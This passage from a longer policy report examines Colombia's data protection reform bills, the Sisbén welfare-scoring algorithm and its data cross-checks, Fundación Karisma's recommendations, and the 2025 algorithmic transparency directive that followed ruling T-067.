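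Such a section would have to change a lot, judging by figures given at the 2024 hearing. Heidy Balanta, director of the Escuela de Privacidad, said that about two years earlier the Procuraduría had responded to an information request by reporting 110 investigations since the law began, 98 of them shelved. She called this zero results, which goes too far, because the other twelve could have been open or ended in discipline. Even so, 110 cases in roughly a decade is very few for the whole Colombian state.

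A specialised section might handle cases faster and with more knowledge of the subject, but it would leave the work divided between two authorities. In 2024, Lucía Camacho of the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales had asked for a single independent authority over both the public and private sectors, which the 2025 bills did not propose. Bill 214 would have widened the gap between the sectors by raising the maximum fine for private bodies to 4,000 monthly minimum wages or 5 per cent of annual operating income.

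Both bills proposed a fixed term for the delegate who runs the SIC's data protection office. Under Bill 214, the head of the SIC would appoint the delegate for five years after a public call for candidates. The government's bill left the appointment to the authorities' discretion but barred them from dismissing the delegate at will.

A fixed five-year term would protect a delegate who investigated a ministry, and it would last longer than a president's four-year term. But the President would still choose the head of the SIC, who would still choose the delegate, so a fixed term would only partly address the doubts Karisma raised in 2017 about the SIC's independence.

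Independence would not solve the capacity problem either. Camacho told the 2024 hearing that she had asked the SIC in 2022 to order the health ministry to delete her CoronApp data, and the case had taken two years. She thought it could have taken longer if the official in charge had not seen her complaint on Twitter. Bill 214 gave the SIC several new tasks, such as approving model contracts for international transfers, but none of its 38 articles provided more staff or money.

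### Where the reform stands

By November 2025, the joined bill had passed its first debate, and the representatives in charge of it had recommended that the full House approve an amended text. Congress then had until 20 June 2026 to complete the remaining three debates.

No reform was in force by August 2026. If Congress missed the June deadline, the bill lapsed, as Bills 156 and 152 had, and its supporters would need to file a new one in the Congress that took its seats in July. It is unclear whether anyone has done so.

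## Data protection arguments applied to welfare scoring and AI

Since no reform is in force, Karisma has had to base its arguments about automated decisions on the 2012 law and other applicable rules. Its main example is the Sisbén, which the National Planning Department (DNP) runs and Karisma began researching in 2019.

### From the survey to a poverty group

*Recomendaciones de derechos humanos para la regulación del uso de datos* (Lopez-Solano, 2023), a report for Karisma, follows the data from the household to the social programme. A contractor of the local Sisbén office asks one member of the household 77 questions, and that person answers for everyone in it. The questions start with the home's walls, floors and toilet, then move on to disabilities, medical treatment, pregnancy, the number of children born, earnings, remittances and debts.

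The local office sends the answers to the DNP, which checks identity numbers and looks for duplicates and people with more than one spouse. An algorithm then places the household in one of four groups: extreme poverty, moderate poverty, vulnerability, or neither poor nor vulnerable. Before a redesign that began in 2016, the algorithm estimated living standards from durable goods and access to public services. The current version, Sisbén IV, predicts the household's capacity to generate income from its members' education, health and work. Households also report their earnings in the survey, but the DNP keeps the model secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much this affects their classification.

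Each body that runs a social programme chooses which groups can apply, so belonging to a group does not by itself entitle anyone to a benefit. At least 19 national programmes use the classification, including subsidised health care, cash transfers, housing, student grants and nurseries. Departments and municipalities can also use it for their own programmes. Lopez-Solano gives the figure of 19 as current in 2023 but cites a policy document from 2016, so the number may well have changed.

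The DNP told Karisma in November 2020 that it had surveyed 21 million people for Sisbén IV, while the previous version had held 38 million in 2018. More recently, El Cronista put the number of people in the system at about 34 million, all of whom would come under a review starting in 2026.

### How a mismatch can cost someone a benefit

The DNP also compares the survey answers with other databases, which it began to introduce in 2014. Lopez-Solano gives the number of databases as 33 in one passage and 36 in others. The itemised list has 33, of which 31 come from 13 public bodies and two from the credit bureaus Experian and TransUnion. The databases include records of identity, health insurance, pension contributions, school enrolment, driving licences, public utilities, victims of the armed conflict and members of indigenous communities.

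The DNP justified the redesign by saying that errors in the old system let more people into social programmes than were poor. This is a reasonable concern, since money spent on people who do not qualify is not available for those who do. But a difficulty arises when two records disagree.

Suppose a woman tells the surveyor that she has lost her job, but the register of social security contributions still shows her as employed. The DNP marks her record "en verificación" (under verification) and informs the municipal office, which has to find her and tell her. If she does not resolve the inconsistency within six months, the DNP notifies the bodies that run the social programmes so they can remove her. She has to collect the evidence even if the mistake is in a register she has never seen.

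A record can be marked even without a mismatch. The operating manual for Sisbén IV proposed marking records based on the number of people in a home, repeated updates, changes of address and an "análisis de vecinos cercanos", which looks for households whose answers are unusual for their area. Frequent moves and updates may indicate fraud, but they are also to be expected from people with insecure work and housing.

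A few days after the government presented Sisbén IV in April 2021, people from the municipality of Soledad contacted Karisma. Their classification had gone up and they did not understand why. López Solano writes in *Datos y dignidad* that some were waiting for verification, some were being refused health care, and others could not get a survey to update their information. Karisma found thousands of complaints on the government's social media accounts and a single answer, that people could dispute the information recorded about them "mas no sobre la clasificación" (but not the classification). The DNP said it was not responsible for the data, and local governments said they were not in charge of the classification.

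These cases show how people can be left without an answer, but not how often this happens. The 2023 report gives no count of people who lost benefits after their records were marked, and its warning that automatic updates could cause mass exclusions is a prediction.

The official answer also takes a narrow view of habeas data. A poverty group assigned to a named household seems to be personal data under Law 1581. The household could then argue that its group must be accurate and verifiable too. But it would struggle to prove that the group was wrong without knowing how the algorithm chose it.

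### Karisma's recommendations

Many of Karisma's recommendations would move the work of correcting errors from the person to the state. Karisma says that when the DNP finds an inconsistency, it should tell the person which item is in doubt, which database contradicts it and which body runs that database. The person could then send evidence to that body, which would have to correct its own records. Until it did, the person would keep their previous classification. Lopez-Solano bases this on the constitutional principle of good faith and on Constitutional Court rulings that place the burden of proof on the authority that doubts a statement.

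Karisma also wants longer deadlines, a right to appeal, and no marks based on predictions or suspicion. Six months can be too short because notice can take months to reach a rural family or a neighbourhood with confusing addresses, and people lose working time when they look for documents.

Access to the survey is a separate problem. The rules allow one update every six months, although a household can become poor suddenly. The 2016 policy document provided national funding only for the first round of surveys. Karisma asked for permanent funding and for the regulations to recognise access to the survey as a fundamental right.

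Karisma objected on accountability grounds that the DNP could change the reasons for marking a record, the data it checked and the deadlines. It wanted fixed rules, a proportionality test for each new database, and consultation with the data protection authority (SIC) before any change. Consultation would be a limited safeguard, because the SIC belongs to the same executive branch as the DNP and cannot fine it. Karisma also wanted the DNP to stop deciding who enters or leaves a programme and to limit itself to classification and verification.

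People living in poverty would help design the survey and the algorithm through neighbourhood councils, patients' organisations and the *madres líderes* who represent benefit recipients. They would also help decide what counts as a legitimate reason to mark a record. This is the most ambitious of the proposals and the least developed, since Lopez-Solano does not explain how such a process would settle disagreements over a statistical model or limited funds.

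### Consent and the purpose of the data

In 2024 Karisma and Privacy International, an organisation based in London, sent a joint submission to the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, an expert who was preparing an official visit to Colombia. They asked for an independent audit of the algorithm, better ways to correct data, and a right to object to automated decisions. They also asked the state to prevent beneficiaries' data from being exploited through sharing without consent.

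The consent argument is only partly convincing under Colombian law. The exception for public bodies probably applies, because Congress has given the DNP the function of targeting social spending. If the DNP compares a survey answer with the school enrolment register, the lack of consent does not by itself make the check unlawful.

The argument is stronger for health data, which are sensitive. It is debatable whether a general power to run a targeting system removes the need for explicit authorization.

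The argument is stronger still for the exchange with Experian. Under the agreement, which Karisma gained access to in 2019, the DNP received details of people's loans, credit cards, arrears and mobile phone lines. In return, it gave Experian access to Sisbén information not classified as confidential, so that the company could develop services for banks that wanted to target credit at poor communities. The exception for public bodies covers information they need, but does not obviously cover information they give a company in exchange.

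Fundación Karisma's *Experimenting with poverty* had already described two data projects as possible violations of the data protection law. One was the exchange with Experian. The other involved the state agency Innpulsa Colombia and gave a third party access to the Sisbén database to predict fraud.

The principle of purpose is a better argument than consent in these cases, and Lopez-Solano relies on it. The Sisbén exists to direct social spending towards people who need it, so using its data to develop products for banks serves a different purpose. Asking for consent would not solve the problem, because people who depend on the Sisbén can't freely refuse, as Karisma had already argued about the Carpeta Ciudadana. The 2023 report therefore recommended ending the agreements with both credit bureaus.

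According to Privacy International, the submission led the Special Rapporteur to urge, in a statement at the end of the visit, that the classification method should not automatically or immediately exclude people, particularly those who are vulnerable. This is close to Karisma's demand that people keep their previous classification while they dispute an error.

### The secrecy of the model

The DNP says publishing the model would create a macroeconomic risk, because people could manipulate their answers to obtain benefits. It relies on a 2003 study of an earlier version of the Sisbén, which found that some variables were open to manipulation and suggested adding decoy questions so that people would not know which answers counted.

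Lopez-Solano replies that the study offered no proof that people would do this. It described municipal authorities manipulating the system for political gain and referred to experience in other countries without citing any. Later versions of the system also corrected some of the design faults the study had identified.

This weakens the DNP's case but does not refute it. If a few answers determine whether a family receives health care or cash, knowing which ones gives the family a reason to adjust what it says and gives a local politician something to trade. But secrecy also prevents researchers from checking whether the model misclassifies certain groups, and applicants from telling a mistake from a correct result they dislike. The DNP could publish the variables and the general logic but withhold the exact weights. This would still help a dishonest applicant, but much less than publishing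 the full formula would.

### The Universal Income Registry

Congress created the Registro Universal de Ingresos (RUI), or Universal Income Registry, in 2023 to become the single instrument for targeting social programmes. The DNP runs the registry, which combines what people declare about their income with data from other public records. Karisma saw the transition as an exceptionally good opportunity to correct the Sisbén's faults, and commented on the draft decree on 12 January 2024.

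Under the draft decree, people had to correct errors with the body responsible for the original record. Fundación Karisma (2024) pointed out that they could do this only if the DNP first told them which record was wrong. It asked that the decree require the DNP to identify the record, set deadlines for the bodies correcting it, and prevent inconsistencies from excluding anyone from the classification. It also wanted the decree to prohibit third-party access and any exchange of data for private benefit, which would prevent a repeat of the Experian agreement.

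Karisma cited two foreign examples. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, used people's data without their consent and profiled them. The Netherlands abandoned it in 2020. In Serbia, automating the benefits system led to mass exclusions of vulnerable people. Both cases show that the danger is real, though both systems differed from the RUI.

The most debatable proposal was that a person's own declaration of income should always prevail over an estimate. Informal workers often leave few records, so an estimate drawn from databases can easily be wrong. But if the declaration always prevails, the cross-checks lose much of their purpose. Karisma's demand for a presumption of good faith is more workable, because the state could still reject a declaration it had proved false.

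Since January 2026 the DNP has been updating the Sisbén with automated checks across databases, and the RUI will gradually replace the current model, as El Cronista reported. Households may move up or down between groups and could lose or gain benefits as a result.

### Ruling T-067 and algorithmic transparency

On 26 February 2025 the Constitutional Court opened another way to obtain information about such systems. Its ruling T-067 again concerned CoronApp, this time in a dispute over access to the app's source code. The Court ordered the code's disclosure, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*. It held that publishing the code would not compromise security or users' personal data, and that the refusal to release it had violated the right of access to public information.

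Unlike habeas data, this right is open to anyone, including a journalist whose name is not in the database.

The Court defined algorithmic transparency as the availability of information that lets people understand how an algorithmic system works and assess its performance. It distinguished perfect transparency, in which people know all the rules and how the developers created the system, from meaningful transparency, in which they know enough to understand and evaluate it. Meaningful transparency requires a plain-language explanation of how the system reached a result and must allow outside audits.

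The Court gave the National Digital Agency, the Procuraduría and the Defensoría del Pueblo (the Ombudsman's office) six months to issue minimum standards for automated decision systems used by the state. In August 2025 Fundación Karisma sent seven comments on their draft. In its *Comentarios*, Karisma called the draft complete and potentially useful, but warned that a directive could have only a limited effect on what public bodies do.

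The Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo published the final text, *Directiva Conjunta No. 007*, on 30 September 2025. Several changes match Karisma's comments, although others may have asked for them too.

The clearest change is that the final list of principles leaves out copyright and begins with the primacy of fundamental rights. The draft had made copyright the first principle of interpretation, even though the state had used it to justify its refusal in the CoronApp case. A body that receives a request for source code must consider whether to release it or provide a meaningful explanation instead. Anyone who receives the code must sign a commitment not to use it commercially, cause harm with it or pass it off as their own.

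Karisma had also asked for a strict reading of the exceptions that public bodies use to withhold information, such as trade secrets and national security. Under the directive, a body that withholds information must show that the exception is in the transparency law, that disclosure would cause probable and specific harm, and that this harm outweighs the public interest in access.

The draft required a system to be explained only to the citizens it affected, which would have excluded journalists and watchdog groups. The final wording drops that limit and covers developing, acquiring and using a system as well as implementing it. Its definition of explainability still refers to "implementers and users", but a separate article gives everyone the right to request information.

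Impact assessment became compulsory for the systems that affect people most, including any that help decide who receives benefits or subsidies. The final text says that public bodies "deberán" (must) adopt such safeguards, where the draft had said "podrán" (may). The assessment must take place before the system starts operating. Later audits remain optional, although Karisma wanted assessment and public participation throughout a system's life, up to its withdrawal.

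The result is weaker on contracts. Karisma had asked for specific guidance on clauses that would balance a supplier's trade secrets against transparency. The directive requires public bodies to include clauses that urge suppliers to provide the information, but leaves those bodies to work out the balance.

Karisma's first comment was that the draft had no accountability mechanisms to make public bodies comply. Karisma suggested restating existing duties from the transparency and petition laws, and asking the Constitutional Court to supervise compliance with its order. The directive provides for training, an annual survey of public bodies, a monitoring group, and support for people who believe a system has violated their rights. The Procuraduría can already discipline officials, but its record on data protection cases gives little reason to expect it to do so often.

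The directive could make a considerable difference to the Sisbén. The DNP should now publish a general description of the variables in its model, its reasons for using an automated system, its measures against bias, and how to challenge a result. It may still withhold details that would compromise the system's security, and it could present its fear of manipulation as a security concern. The duty to assess a system before launch fits the RUI better than the Sisbén, which was already in operation.

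Public bodies had until 30 March 2026 to comply, according to *Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. At least one, the Agencia de Renovación del Territorio, has responded formally, with an *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* stating that it uses no algorithmic or automated decision systems. Such a declaration is easy to make when an agency has nothing to disclose, so the DNP's disclosures about the Sisbén and the RUI would be a much better test of compliance.

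### Where other rules are needed

Data protection law works best when someone can point to a wrong record or an improper use. A person can demand the correction of an outdated salary, and the purpose principle can rule out giving welfare data to a bank's supplier. But even if every record in the Sisbén were correct, the model could still underestimate poverty in a particular region or among people with a certain kind of work, and correcting one household's file would not reveal the pattern. *Datos y dignidad* describes a related problem, which is that the Sisbén measures an abstract poor person and misses forms of vulnerability other than low income. Finding such errors requires access to the model and to results for whole groups, and correcting them may require a new definition of poverty.

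The SIC has tried to apply the existing law to AI. In its Circular Externa 002 of August 2024, it asked for a privacy impact study before developing AI systems likely to pose a high risk to people. It also told controllers to refrain from processing personal data, or take precautions, when they are uncertain about potentially serious harm. This brings data protection closer to the kind of prior assessment Karisma has wanted since 2015.

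The two data protection bills of 2025 would have let people object to certain automated decisions, as Karisma and Privacy International had asked. How much this helped someone in the Sisbén would depend on which step counted as the decision. The algorithm assigns the group, but another public body formally grants or refuses the benefit. If the right covered only the final step, it might not apply once an official had signed the decision, even if the official had only read the group from a screen.

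Administrative law may already limit automated welfare decisions. The *Informe nacional de Colombia* notes that the relevant decree defines automation as taking place in internal steps before a decision, and concludes that Colombian law does not authorise fully automated administrative decisions. On this reading, the DNP could use software to detect an inconsistency, but a public body could not let the software remove someone from a programme without a human decision.

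Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a general law on AI. A bill filed on 28 July 2025 would have regulated systems based on their risk. AI regulation was on the new government's agenda and still before Congress in late August 2026, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026).
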